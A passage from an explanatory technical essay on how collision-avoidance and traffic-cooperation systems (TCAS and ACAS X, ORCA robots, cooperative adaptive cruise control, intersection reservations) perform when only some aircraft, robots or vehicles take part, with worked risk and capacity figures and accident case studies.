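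Partial adoption of TCAS also brings more benefit than partial adoption of V2X radio. The table below applies the American figures to different adoption rates, assuming that aircraft meet at random, all have altitude-reporting transponders, and all pilots with TCAS follow it. The last column shows the risk that would remain if TCAS worked only when both aircraft had it, as car-to-car warnings do.

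| Share of aircraft with TCAS | Risk remaining | Risk remaining if both needed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 93.1% | 99.8% |
| 25% | 61.0% | 93.8% |
| 50% | 31.5% | 75.4% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 20.3% |

At 25% adoption, TCAS would remove 39% of the risk instead of 6%. The first airline to buy it would have gained nearly the full benefit against everyone else's aircraft, because they already had transponders. But that benefit still depends on other aircraft carrying transponders. Against a glider without one, the risk ratio is 100%, meaning TCAS removes none of the risk.

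### Unresolved and induced risk

Espindle and colleagues divide the remaining risk into unresolved and induced risk. Unresolved risk comes from near collisions that happen with or without TCAS. Risk is induced when following TCAS's advice brings aircraft into a near collision that would not have happened otherwise.

Both risks below are percentages of the near collisions that would happen if neither aircraft had TCAS. When both aircraft have version 7.1 and both pilots respond, the unresolved risk (near collisions that still happen) is 1.28%, and the induced risk (new ones that TCAS causes) is 0.31%. If one pilot ignores the advice, unresolved risk rises about fourfold, to 5.34%, and induced risk rises about fourteenfold, to 4.27%.

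In this invented example, good advice can cause a near collision if one pilot doesn't follow it. Aircraft A is level at 10,000 feet. Aircraft B is 25 seconds from passing it, climbing through 9,200 feet at 2,000 feet per minute. A controller has told B's pilot to stop at 9,500 feet, so without any advice from TCAS the aircraft would pass 500 feet apart. But TCAS doesn't receive the controller's instruction, so it predicts that B will reach 10,033 feet. It advises A to descend and B to keep climbing.

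If both pilots comply, A passes at about 9,540 feet and B almost 500 feet above it. If B's pilot ignores TCAS and levels off at 9,500 as planned, A descends to within about 40 feet of B's altitude. TCAS may detect in time that B has levelled off and change its advice to A, but its estimates lag behind sudden manoeuvres, and A's pilot needs a few seconds to react.

The induced part of the risk comes from coordinating with an agent that doesn't do its share, but it is much smaller than the benefit. In the American model, following TCAS removes about 90% of the risk even when the other pilot ignores it, so a pilot who doubts that the other will respond should still follow the advice.

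### How often pilots respond

Kuchar and Drumm studied real pilots' responses using data from a radar near Boston, which recorded 1,725 events with resolution advisories between June 2005 and January 2006. When TCAS issued a climb advisory, only 13% of pilots responded as quickly and strongly as TCAS is designed for. Another 63% moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction.

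Some of the pilots in that 24% had probably seen the other aircraft and judged the advice unnecessary, often correctly. But flying opposite to the advice is worse than ignoring it, because it can cancel the other aircraft's manoeuvre. The simulated pilots in the 9.61% case just continued on their course, so that figure may understate the danger from real pilots.

If each pilot independently ignores TCAS one time in ten, and TCAS has no effect when both ignore it, then with the American figures the risk ratio between two aircraft with TCAS rises from 1.6% to 4.0%. A quarter of that 4.0% comes from the 1% of encounters in which neither pilot responds.

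A late response can also do harm. In simulations of the Global Hawk, a large military drone piloted from the ground, risk rose sharply when the response delay exceeded 10 to 15 seconds. With long enough delays, a collision was more likely with TCAS than without it, because the drone could carry out an instruction that no longer suited the situation.

Sometimes pilots misunderstand the instruction. Version 7.0 could announce "adjust vertical speed, adjust" to instruct a pilot to climb or descend more slowly. Between 2001 and 2005, monitoring by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found an unexpectedly high number of pilots doing the opposite, such as climbing faster. Version 7.1 announces "level off, level off" instead.

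### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing were flying at 36,000 feet on a collision course over southern Germany, after a series of errors at the air traffic control centre. Both aircraft had TCAS. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, TCAS told the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend.

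The DHL crew followed TCAS and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb faster and the DHL crew to descend faster, but it never reversed either instruction. The aircraft collided about 35 seconds after the first advisories, and all 71 people aboard died.

Reversing the advice would probably have prevented the collision. The Russian crew were already descending, so an instruction to descend would have matched what they were doing, and the DHL crew had been following TCAS and would presumably have climbed. TCAS version 7.0 could reverse its advice, but only the aircraft with the lower address could start the reversal, and that was the Russian one. Its computer projected its path as if its pilots were obeying the instruction to climb. On that path the separation looked adequate until the last few seconds, so the computer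 did not reverse the advice.

If the DHL aircraft had had the lower address, its computer would have predicted the collision. But version 7.0 also prohibited reversals when two aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically, to prevent reversals just as they crossed in altitude. These two stayed within 100 feet throughout, so they would probably have collided anyway.

Researchers funded by Eurocontrol proposed two changes. TCAS would check whether its own aircraft was actually moving as instructed and, if not, use the actual vertical speed in its predictions. It would also drop the 100-foot rule. With both changes, TCAS would have reversed its advice at Überlingen whichever aircraft had the lower address. Like Parker's robots, the new software relies on observed behaviour rather than on the assumption that an agent, in this case the aircraft's own pilot, is doing its job.

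Researchers identified ten events in Europe, including the Überlingen collision, in which a pilot flew against a TCAS instruction, TCAS issued no reversal, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. Eurocontrol estimated that more than 50 such events happened in European skies each year, enough to cause a collision about once every four years.

Version 7.1 includes both changes. Kuchar and Drumm report simulations in which two aircraft had TCAS and one pilot didn't follow it. Where the new logic made a difference, it increased the separation in 92% of those cases, prevented a near collision in 22% and caused one in 2%. But it makes no difference in most encounters. Upgrading both aircraft lowers the risk ratio against a pilot who ignores TCAS from 23.1% to 20.2% in the European model, and from 9.85% to 9.61% in the American one. The software can therefore remove some of the risk from a pilot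 who doesn't respond, but persuading that pilot to respond would remove far more.

### ACAS X

TCAS consists of many if-then rules, and changing one can affect the others in ways that are hard to predict. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces them with a table that engineers compute in advance. In the vertical version, each entry covers a combination of relative altitude, the two vertical speeds, the previous advice and the time left, and gives an expected penalty for each possible instruction. The penalty is very large for a collision and small for issuing or reversing an instruction. The calculation works backwards from the moment of collision. In flight, the computer picks the instruction with the lowest expected penalty.

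This calculation assumes that the other aircraft accelerates randomly and that the pilot responds after a random delay, whereas TCAS assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line and that the pilot responds after exactly five seconds. Under the calculation's assumptions, when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, the best choice can be to wait until it is clearer whether the other aircraft will end up above or below.

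ACAS X coordinates in the same way as TCAS, with the aircraft with the lower address leading, because the two systems will be in use alongside each other for many years. This avoids a split like the one between the two kinds of V2X radio. ICAO's council approved the rules for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, on 7 March 2022 (ICAO, *Adoption of Amendment 91 to Annex 10, Volume IV*, 2022). But in early 2026 no ACAS Xa equipment was available for the type of airliner in the Washington collision, and the standards for ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, were still in draft.

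### The Washington collision

The airliner that collided with an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025 had a working TCAS. The helicopter carried the kind of transponder that answers TCAS queries, so TCAS did not need ADS-B broadcasts from the helicopter to issue an instruction to avoid it. But TCAS does not issue these instructions, called resolution advisories, to a descending aircraft less than 900 feet above the ground. The two aircraft collided at 278 feet above sea level, where TCAS could alert the airliner's crew to nearby traffic but could not tell them how to avoid it.

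The NTSB's final accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), explains that designers chose this limit because aircraft waiting on the runway used to set off alerts in aircraft about to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so the limit could be lower, but nobody changed it.

The helicopter's ADS-B was switched on, but incorrect settings from its installation stopped it from broadcasting. The airliner had no ADS-B receiver (ADS-B In). One could have helped even without the helicopter's broadcasts, because ground stations can often relay the positions of aircraft that have a transponder but don't broadcast. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) estimates that a collision-avoidance system using ADS-B In could have given the airliner's crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision,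 about 40 seconds before the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the airliner.

The NTSB also simulated the accident with ACAS Xa. When the NTSB lowered the altitude limit, the airliner's crew received an instruction to manoeuvre, and the risk of collision fell by more than 90%. The risk also fell significantly if the helicopter had ACAS Xr. These results apply to the circumstances of one accident, so they are not comparable with the risk ratios from 500,000 encounters. A lower limit would cause more unnecessary alerts close to the ground, so the NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate whether a lower limit is safe before requiring one.

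The board's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA, which placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, failed to review its routes and the available data regularly, and did not act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The board also blamed the air traffic system for relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the helicopter crew for failing to do so effectively. It named two further causes: the overloaded control tower, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors, which led the crew to fly above the route's maximum altitude. It listed the limits of the alerting systems on both aircraft only as a contributing factor.

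This affects how much to expect from a better channel. Collision avoidance is the last of several safety layers, and here the earlier layers had put the aircraft on crossing paths a few hundred feet above a river. According to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026), Homendy has said the collision would not have happened if both aircraft had had ADS-B In. That is plausible given the 59 seconds, but the pilots would still have had to notice the alert and act on it.

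Since 1 January 2020, American rules have required aircraft in most controlled airspace to broadcast their position using ADS-B Out, but not to receive broadcasts from other aircraft. If every aircraft broadcasts and a tenth can receive, at least one of the two crews can detect the other aircraft by ADS-B in 19% of encounters. If half can receive, the share is 75%.

Congress is close to changing this. On 7 December 2026, leaders of the House and Senate committees announced a compromise version of the ROTOR Act. It would require any aircraft that must have ADS-B Out to have ADS-B In as well by 31 December 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). The requirement would cover airliners, business jets, private aircraft and military aircraft. The FAA would also have to plan for wider use of ACAS X.

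The bill would narrow the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), the exemption would no longer apply to routine flights, proficiency flights or flights carrying other federal officials. The helicopter near Washington was on a pilot's annual evaluation flight. Special missions would remain exempt, so some aircraft would still fly without broadcasting. When the leaders announced the deal, neither chamber had voted on the final text, but the leaders expected it to pass at the end of the year as part of a larger package.

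### Robots that each make half the correction

Mobile robots often avoid each other using optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which van den Berg, Guy, Lin and Manocha introduced in *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance*. It divides the work differently from TCAS. Robots that use ORCA send no messages. Each observes the others' positions, velocities and sizes, and assumes that they follow the same rule.

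Suppose robots A and B are discs with velocities v_A and v_B. What matters for a collision is their relative velocity, v_A − v_B. Some relative velocities would make the discs touch within a chosen time, such as ten seconds. Drawn as arrows from a single point, these velocities fill a cone that opens towards B, with its tip cut off. If the current relative velocity is inside the cone, the robots are on a collision course. Let u be the smallest change that would bring it to the edge of the cone, and let n be the direction pointing straight out of the cone there. ORCA allows A any new velocity v for which

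(v − (v_A + ½u)) · n ≥ 0.

A must make at least half the correction. B follows the same rule with the signs reversed, and the two halves add up to u. Each other nearby robot adds another such condition, and A picks the allowed velocity closest to its preferred velocity.

Suppose both robots have a radius of half a metre, so they touch when their centres are one metre apart. Their centres start ten metres apart, and the robots approach almost exactly head-on, each at one metre per second. Their relative speed is two metres per second, and the sine of the angle between the cone's axis and its edge is 1/10, the contact distance divided by the starting distance. The required correction is 2 × 1/10 = 0.2 metres per second, almost all of it sideways, and each robot contributes 0.1 metres per second.

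The table shows how close their centres come if each robot makes a single correction and then holds its course.

| A's share | B's share | Closest distance between centres | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | Half | 1.0 m | They just clear each other |
| Half | None | 0.5 m | They collide |
| All | None | 1.0 m | They just clear each other |
| All | All | 2.0 m | They pass with a metre to spare |

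ORCA fails in the second row because A makes only half of the avoidance manoeuvre and B doesn't make the other half. B may be a non-member, such as a cart that someone is pushing, or a robot whose sensors have failed. In general, the two agents' shares of the manoeuvre have to add up to at least one.

Real robots recalculate many times, which reduces the harm. At each step, A makes half of the remaining correction. If A decides once a second, it makes five decisions before contact, and the discs overlap by only about three centimetres. A slightly larger safety margin would prevent this overlap. But if the robots meet at a blind corner and A has time for only one decision, it will have made only half the correction when they collide.

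A can fix this by replacing ½u with u, which means taking full responsibility for avoiding the collision. A then clears B whether or not B reacts, much as TCAS instructs each pilot to provide the whole separation. If B does the same, the extra correction is redundant. In the example, each robot would move sideways at 0.2 metres per second instead of 0.1, and they would leave a metre more space than they need.

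That does little harm in an empty hall, but it can cause trouble when the robots recalculate. After two full corrections, each robot has more room than it needs and turns back towards its original course. If both turn back together, they are on a collision course again and both swerve again. The robots avoid this oscillation if each makes half the correction. In a crowd, taking full responsibility for avoiding every neighbour also rules out many more velocities, and may leave a robot with none that satisfies every condition.

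A sensible compromise is for a robot to make half the correction when it meets a robot known to use ORCA and the full correction for everything else, since a detour is usually far less harmful than a collision.

Full responsibility doesn't help if the robots dodge to the same side. When they meet almost exactly head-on, a small sensor error can make A swerve to its left and B to its right, which is the same side of the corridor. Their corrections then cancel, and they collide no matter how far each moves. TCAS prevents the vertical version of this with a message, but ORCA has no such message.

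Turning is also harder to coordinate than climbing. Katz and colleagues point out that two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn the same way, for example both to their right, while an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way from it. When their paths cross at an angle, the best combination of turns is less clear. ACAS Xu, a version for drones that can turn as well as climb, therefore has a second table for choosing what to tell the other aircraft. If the other aircraft can't receive the message, the drone must choose a turn that works without its cooperation.

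## Cooperative vehicles among human drivers

A car in a motorway lane has little room to turn, so the main benefit of cooperating with the car ahead is being able to follow it more closely. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) measures the distance and speed of the car ahead with on-board sensors, usually radar, and holds a time gap the driver sets. The time gap is the distance between the two cars divided by the follower's speed. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang et al., 2024) describes Nissans that offer gaps of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds.

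Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds radio messages to adaptive cruise control (ACC), so a car can detect braking by the car ahead almost as soon as it begins. *Leading Cruise Control in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020) describes a common arrangement in which each car also receives messages from the first car in the line. Unlike ACC, which works behind any car, CACC needs the car in front to send these messages.

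### The stopping margin

Suppose two cars drive at speed v and the one ahead brakes to a stop with deceleration B. The follower brakes with deceleration b after a delay of τ seconds. To stop a distance s short of the other car, it needs a gap of at least

s + vτ + v²/(2b) − v²/(2B).

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) uses the same calculation without the delay term to find the highest speed at which an automated car can avoid a collision if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible.

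At 108 km/h, v is 30 m/s. We assume the car ahead brakes at 7 m/s², the follower brakes at 6 m/s², and s is 2 metres. We also assume the delays in the table.

| Follower | Delay | Gap needed | Time gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human driver | 1.5 s | 57.7 m | 1.9 s |
| ACC | 1.0 s | 42.7 m | 1.4 s |
| CACC | 0.3 s | 21.7 m | 0.7 s |

The follower's weaker brakes account for 10.7 metres in every row, and a faster warning doesn't reduce that distance. Many people follow more closely than 1.9 seconds. They usually avoid a crash because cars ahead rarely brake that hard and they can often see hazards beyond the car in front.

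A car with CACC has to fall back to its sensors when it follows a non-member. *Influence of CAV Clustering Strategies on Mixed Traffic Flow Characteristics* (2020) describes the usual fallback, in which the car reverts to ACC and a longer gap. The car also has to do this if the radio of the car ahead fails, but then it starts out too close. If it drops back at 2 metres per second, it takes 10.5 seconds to open the gap from 21.7 to 42.7 metres. If the car ahead brakes fully at the start of that period, the follower hits it at a closing speed of about 33 km/h.

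The follower should start dropping back after about half a second of silence, since a working radio nearby is rarely silent that long. Dropping back unnecessarily wastes only a little road space.

### String stability

A gap that is long enough to prevent a collision can still be too short for smooth traffic. If each driver brakes slightly harder than the driver ahead, a tap on the brakes at the front of a line becomes a full stop further back. A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance doesn't grow from car to car. For small changes in speed, the condition is

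|V_follower(ω) / V_ahead(ω)| ≤ 1 for every frequency ω,

where V is the size of a car's speed oscillation at that frequency. If the ratio is 1.1, a dip of 1 metre per second grows to 6.7 metres per second after 20 cars. If it is 0.9, the dip shrinks to 0.12.

A simple ACC controller shows how this limits the gap. Let the car's acceleration be k₁ times the error in its gap plus k₂ times the difference between the two cars' speeds. If the car responds without delay, the condition reduces to

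k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2,

where T is the time gap. With k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 0.6, T must be at least 1.36 seconds. Now suppose that the car ahead also transmits its acceleration, and that the follower adds 70% of it to its own. The right-hand side falls from 2 to 0.6, and a gap of 0.46 seconds is enough. Radar gives distance and relative speed, so without the message the follower has to work out the other car's acceleration from how these change, which takes time. Delays in the radio, engine and brakes make the real minimum gaps longer.

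If the messages stop and this car keeps its 0.7-second gap, it amplifies some slow oscillations by almost 9%. Ten such cars in a row would more than double them. The longer fallback gap therefore protects the traffic behind as well as the car itself.

### Capacity and risk at different adoption rates

Shladover and colleagues (2012) simulated a motorway using the time gaps that ordinary drivers had chosen in a field test. They found that adaptive cruise control (ACC) was unlikely to change lane capacity much. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) increased it greatly, but only at moderate to high adoption. *Clustering Strategies of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2019) lists other simulations, including one that reached 3,600 vehicles per hour per lane at 90% adoption and another that reached 4,250 at full adoption.

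A rough calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose cars are 5 metres long, travel at 108 km/h in random order, and follow the car ahead by 1.5 seconds with a human driver or 0.7 seconds with CACC. Without any CACC, a lane then carries 2,160 vehicles an hour. The table shows how this capacity changes as more cars use CACC, depending on how members follow a non-member.

| Adoption rate | Fallback gap 1.5 s | Fallback gap 2.0 s | All other cars have send-only boxes |
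| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2,170 | 2,110 | 2,270 |
| 25% | 2,230 | 2,100 | 2,450 |
| 50% | 2,450 | 2,260 | 2,840 |
| 90% | 3,530 | 3,380 | 3,800 |
| 100% | 4,150 | 4,150 | 4,150 |

A short gap needs two members in a row, so its use follows the same square law as car-to-car warnings. The last column shows the case where the car ahead always transmits, so every member can use CACC. At 25% adoption, the boxes that make this possible add as much capacity as doubling the number of members would. Shladover and colleagues also found that such boxes produce gains at lower levels of adoption.

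Studies disagree about how much cooperative vehicles improve traffic at low adoption. *Traffic Flow Impacts of Converting an HOV Lane* (Xiao, Wang and van Arem, 2020) reports marginal benefits at low adoption, and a study that USDOT summarises noted capacity improvements once adoption reached 40%. But *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) cites work in which connected and automated cars improved traffic across a network even at low adoption and without special lanes.

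Part of the difference probably comes from the assumed fallback gap. With a 1.5-second gap, capacity never falls below its starting level, but with a 2.0-second gap it falls at first and doesn't recover until 38% of cars are members. The studies also measure different things. When a road is nearly full, a 2% gain in capacity can shorten queues noticeably, so a study of travel times may find a benefit where one of capacity finds almost none.

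Davis notes in *Effect of adaptive cruise control systems on mixed traffic flow* that adaptive cruise control (ACC) suppresses jams in simulations of simple car-following but has shown little benefit where a slip road joins a motorway. He therefore simulated ACC cars that also watch the other lane and open a gap before the merge. When half the cars did this, throughput was 18% higher than with all-manual traffic. At moderate demand, only the cars already on the motorway had to make room, so drivers joining from the slip road needed no equipment. At high demand, the merging cars had to cooperate as well.

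Planners can also bring members together by reserving a lane for them. But on a four-lane motorway with 10% adoption, members would fill less than half of that lane even at ordinary following gaps, and everyone else would have to crowd into the other three. *The Effectiveness of Managed Lane Strategies for the Near-term Deployment* (2019) simulated a stretch of Interstate 66 in Virginia and concluded that a dedicated CACC lane would be premature below 30% adoption for this reason. Letting members share an existing carpool or toll lane was more flexible.

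Simulated figures for risk are scarcer than figures for capacity. *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage* (2025) tests a design that lets a vehicle join a cooperative platoon even when it is behind an unconnected car, whereas simpler designs fall back to ACC. When 80% of traffic was connected, these platoons improved the study's measure of risk by 16.9%, comfort by 22.6% and fuel consumption by 8.7%. Comfort and fuel use were already significantly better than with ACC alone when 20% of vehicles were connected and automated and 40% were connected. The risk figure comes from simulated driving, so it is weaker evidence than a fall in crashes would be.

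A connected car can find a partner much more easily if it can use messages from further ahead. At 25% adoption, the car directly ahead is connected 25% of the time, but at least one of the next three is connected 58% of the time. *Connected cruise control* uses these messages, and *Connected Cruise and Traffic Control for Pairs of Connected Automated Vehicles* (2022) reports that it has outperformed ACC in experiments. But a connected car behind an unconnected one still has to leave the gap it would need using only its sensors, because the driver ahead may brake for a reason not included in any message.

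### The unwarned follower

A member that reacts faster can endanger a human driver behind it. Suppose three cars drive in a line at 90 km/h. The last driver is 25 metres behind the middle car, can see the first car's brake lights through the middle car's windows, and takes 1.5 seconds to react.

If a person with the same reaction time as the last driver drives the middle car, both see the first car's brake lights and brake at the same time. At equal deceleration, the gap between them stays at 25 metres. If the middle car has CACC, it brakes after 0.3 seconds, which keeps it from hitting the first car, but the last car brakes 1.2 seconds later. The last car needs a 30-metre gap to avoid a collision and has only 25 metres, so if both cars brake at 7 m/s², it hits the middle car at about 30 km/h.

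If the middle vehicle is a lorry, or the first car is round a bend, the last driver can't see past the vehicle ahead. The last driver brakes 1.5 seconds after that vehicle does, whether a person or a computer is driving it, so the computer's quick reaction doesn't change the gap the last car needs. But a member may brake for a warning about something nobody can see, such as the tree beyond the bend, when a human driver in the same place would not yet have braked.

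An early warning also gives the member room to brake gently. The next table shows the gap the driver behind needs if they react after 1.5 seconds and then brake at 7 m/s².

| Member's deceleration (m/s²) | Distance the member needs to stop | Gap the driver behind needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 45 m | 37.5 m |
| 5 | 63 m | 19.6 m |
| 3 | 104 m | 5.9 m |
| 2 | 156 m | 3.2 m |

Gentler braking by the member helps because the driver behind can make up for a late start by braking harder. A driver who only matches the member's deceleration still needs a gap of 37.5 metres in every row, but the driver doesn't have to brake at full strength to need less. If the member brakes at 3 m/s² and the driver behind at 5 m/s², a gap of 8.4 metres is enough.

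A member vehicle with several hundred metres' notice of a fallen tree can easily protect the driver behind by braking gently, but it can't do so when the car just ahead brakes hard. To prepare for that, it could keep a longer gap than its own reaction time requires whenever someone is close behind, and use some of that gap to brake more gently. The longer gap uses up road capacity that CACC was meant to free.

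*Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) proposes member vehicles that respond to the vehicles behind them as well as those ahead. It models a single lane and leaves overtaking to later work, but suggests that drivers are less likely to overtake a car that takes their interests into account. The best evidence from real roads and test tracks is indirect, because it concerns how human drivers fare behind a car that deliberately drives smoothly, with no emergency warning involved.

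### One smooth car on a ring road

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around. The researchers asked the drivers to follow the car ahead and close any gap that opened. Stop-and-go waves soon appeared, although nothing blocked the track. The researchers then changed how one car controlled its speed. The other drivers received no messages and continued as before.

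The controlled car aimed for the average speed of the traffic and slowed below it only when the gap ahead became too small. When the car in front sped up, the controlled car let a gap open to absorb the next slowdown. In experiment A, software held a target speed that the researchers set. In B, a trained person did the same using the speedometer. In C, software used the car's own average speed over the previous 38 seconds. The table compares the period with waves to the best period with control active.

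| Change across all cars | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variation in speed | −80.8% | −49.5% | −54.7% |
| Fuel consumption | −42.5% | −22.1% | −28.1% |
| Hard-braking events | −98.6% | −76.2% | −74.4% |
| Throughput | +14.1% | +9.8% | −2.5% |

The fall in hard braking is the most relevant result for the unwarned follower, because almost all of these cars had human drivers. It supports the idea that when one car avoids braking suddenly, the cars behind it don't have to brake suddenly either. B also shows that the car in front doesn't need to be automated.

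In A, the control worked best at a target speed of 7.5 metres per second. When the researchers raised the target to 8, the car caught up with the traffic ahead and had to slow down, which brought the wave back. These are single runs, and choosing the best period of each overstates the control's benefit. Drivers also could not overtake, whereas on a motorway they may move into the gap.

One automated car can offset the amplification from many human drivers, whether or not their cars have radios, because the effects multiply along the line. If every human driver amplifies a disturbance by 5% and an automated car cuts it by 40%, the automated car can offset the ten human drivers behind it. At 4% adoption there are 24 human drivers for each automated car, so each automated car would have to cut the disturbance by 69% to offset them.

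*Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models* (2025) simulates 20 cars behind a lead car whose movements were recorded on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Replacing three of the 20 human drivers with automated cars cut the study's measure of total acceleration by 82% and fuel use by 24%. These reductions are probably close to the most three cars could achieve, because the method optimises their driving against a known recording.

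### A hundred cars near Nashville

In November 2022, a group of universities and carmakers tested the idea in morning traffic on the same road. They put 100 cars with modified cruise control among the commuters and filmed about four miles of the motorway with 276 cameras. A server combined live traffic data with reports from the cars and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. The commercial traffic data was about three minutes old when it arrived. In 97 of the cars, a small computer changed the ordinary cruise control's speed and gap settings by simulating button presses, so the manufacturer's safety functions stayed in place.

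The project trained the controllers for these cars by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a score. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early score counted only the automated car's own fuel use. Even when that car saved fuel, traffic as a whole did not. The next controller was trained over a longer period, with a score that also counted the fuel used by the 24 human-driven cars behind it, and fuel economy across all the cars rose by 20% in simulation. A controller that benefits its own car therefore doesn't automatically help non-members, and a designer may have to include them in the score.

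The cars did not remove the waves on the road, and Lee and colleagues had not expected so few cars to do so. The controllers were active 38% of the time on Wednesday 16 November and 78% of the time on Thursday. The researchers attribute the increase to greater driver comfort and more reliable communication, but Jang and colleagues report that the server responded slowly or not at all on Thursday, so comfort may have mattered more. In one wave on Wednesday, the disturbance shrank as it passed two cars with active controllers, grew as it passed four with inactive ones, and shrank again as it passed several with active ones. A working controller would produce this pattern, but the evidence comes from a single wave.

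The team ran no automated cars on the Tuesday, but bad weather makes that day a poor guide to how traffic would have moved without the 100 cars. Jang and colleagues so compared traffic close behind an active car with traffic further back. Speeds varied less and estimated fuel use was lower close behind the active cars. In slower traffic, a combined measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 29% smaller within 300 metres behind an active car than between 300 and 600 metres behind.

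This is consistent with a smoothing effect, but drivers may also have been more likely to switch the controller on where traffic was already steady. Average speed was also lower near the active cars. The project's often-quoted 9.1% improvement in miles per gallon comes from a simulation in which 4% of cars were automated, not from road measurements.

Hayat and colleagues analysed one Toyota in the same test, which controlled its acceleration directly. The variance of speed was 52% lower in the 400 metres behind the car than in the 1,400 metres ahead of it. The reduction was 22% over the first 1,000 metres behind the car, but over 1,400 metres the variance was 5% higher than ahead. A lane without an automated car showed no such break in the wave. This is clearer evidence than the fleet average, but it also comes from a single wave.

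Most of the benefit reached drivers within about 600 metres behind an active car, or 30 cars if congested traffic has one car every 20 metres. At 4% adoption and in random order, 71% of drivers would have at least one active car among the 30 ahead of them, while 4% would have an equipped car directly ahead, as CACC requires.

When the server's data was missing, the Toyota used its own sensors to estimate a steady speed from the recent average speed of the car ahead. Without the channel, it lost information about distant traffic but could still smooth nearby traffic. *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles(CAV) In California*, from California's transport department (Caltrans), reports a noticeably smoother drive and lower fuel use in smaller tests in late 2023, but gives no figures. None of these tests was large enough to measure crashes.

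### Reserving a path through an intersection

Traffic smoothing works when a few per cent of vehicles adopt it because the other drivers only have to follow, but an intersection without traffic lights requires far more of them. In the reservation system that the computer scientists Dresner and Stone developed, each approaching car sends a controller its arrival time, speed and intended path. The controller confirms the request unless the car would occupy the same part of the intersection at the same time as a car with an earlier reservation. If the controller refuses, the car slows down and sends a new request.

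A car 5 metres long at 54 km/h needs about 0.6 seconds to clear a crossing lane 3.5 metres wide. An intersection controller that takes reservations can let another car cross shortly afterwards, whereas a traffic light might hold that car for half a minute. A lost message is harmless as long as any car without a confirmed reservation stops at the line, but a car that isn't equipped to use reservations may not stop.

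To admit human drivers, Dresner and Stone added traffic lights. People enter on green, while a member can also cross on red if the controller finds it a free path. According to the 2020 survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management*, performance dropped significantly when only 5% to 10% of drivers were human. Members with a free path were stuck behind people waiting at a red light. If a member has ten cars ahead of it in the queue, the chance that at least one has a human driver is 40% when 5% of drivers are human and 65% when 10% are.

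This version therefore gives its full benefit only above about 95% adoption. The survey cites a US government estimate that connected and automated vehicles might take 25 to 30 years to make up 95% of the fleet, even if the government had required the radio in new cars.

*Technical Report* (2022) proposes a hybrid system and criticises most later reservation schemes for ignoring human drivers or relying on simplistic simulations. *Safe Intersection Management for Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-Driven and Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) bases its protocol on the habits of human drivers, combines it with traffic lights, and gives a formal proof of safety. Such a proof holds only if people behave as the model assumes, so a driver who runs a red light may still cause a crash.

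A system that keeps traffic lights can start at any adoption rate, since human drivers lose little if members only use space that would otherwise stay empty. How much members gain depends on who is at the front of each queue. At adoption rate p, an average of p/(1 − p) members per queue reach the line before a human driver blocks the rest. This average is one car for every nine queues at 10% adoption, one car per queue at 50%, nine at 90% and 19 at 95%. A separate lane for members would remove the blocking, but at low adoption it would be mostly empty, as on the motorway. *Technical Report* also predicts little benefit from reserving space for whole groups of cars at once until adoption is substantial.

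## How warning some drivers changes what everyone does

A driver who expects the car to warn of trouble ahead may drive faster when no warning comes, which puts others at risk, including those without a radio. Proofs and simulations of mixed traffic often leave this out because they assume that people will keep driving as they do now. Game theorists have worked out when the faster driving could cancel the benefit of the warnings, or even cause more accidents than there would be without them.

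### The hazard-warning game

Gould and Brown (2022), in *On Partial Adoption of Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication*, model a very large population of drivers, a share y of whom are members. Each driver chooses to drive carefully or recklessly. If there is an accident on the road, a reckless driver may become involved in it and loses r on average, where r is greater than 1. If there is no accident, a careful driver loses 1 for the wasted time. In the other two cases, the driver loses nothing.

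The probability of an accident, p(d), rises with the share d of all drivers who are reckless. If an accident happens, the channel detects it with probability q, which grows with adoption. The designer then shows the warning to members with probability β. There are no false alarms, so members who see a warning always drive carefully.

Let P be the overall probability of an accident. A non-member expects to lose 1 − P by driving carefully and rP by driving recklessly, and therefore chooses care when

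P > 1 / (1 + r).

A member who sees no warning knows a little more. Suppose that the accident probability is 23% and that members get warnings of 70% of accidents. When no warning comes, the probability that there is an accident falls to about 8%. In general, if k = βq is the probability that an accident produces a warning, Bayes' rule gives P(1 − k) / (1 − kP) for the probability of an accident without one. The unwarned member chooses care when this exceeds 1 / (1 + r), which rearranges to

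P > 1 / (1 + r(1 − k)).

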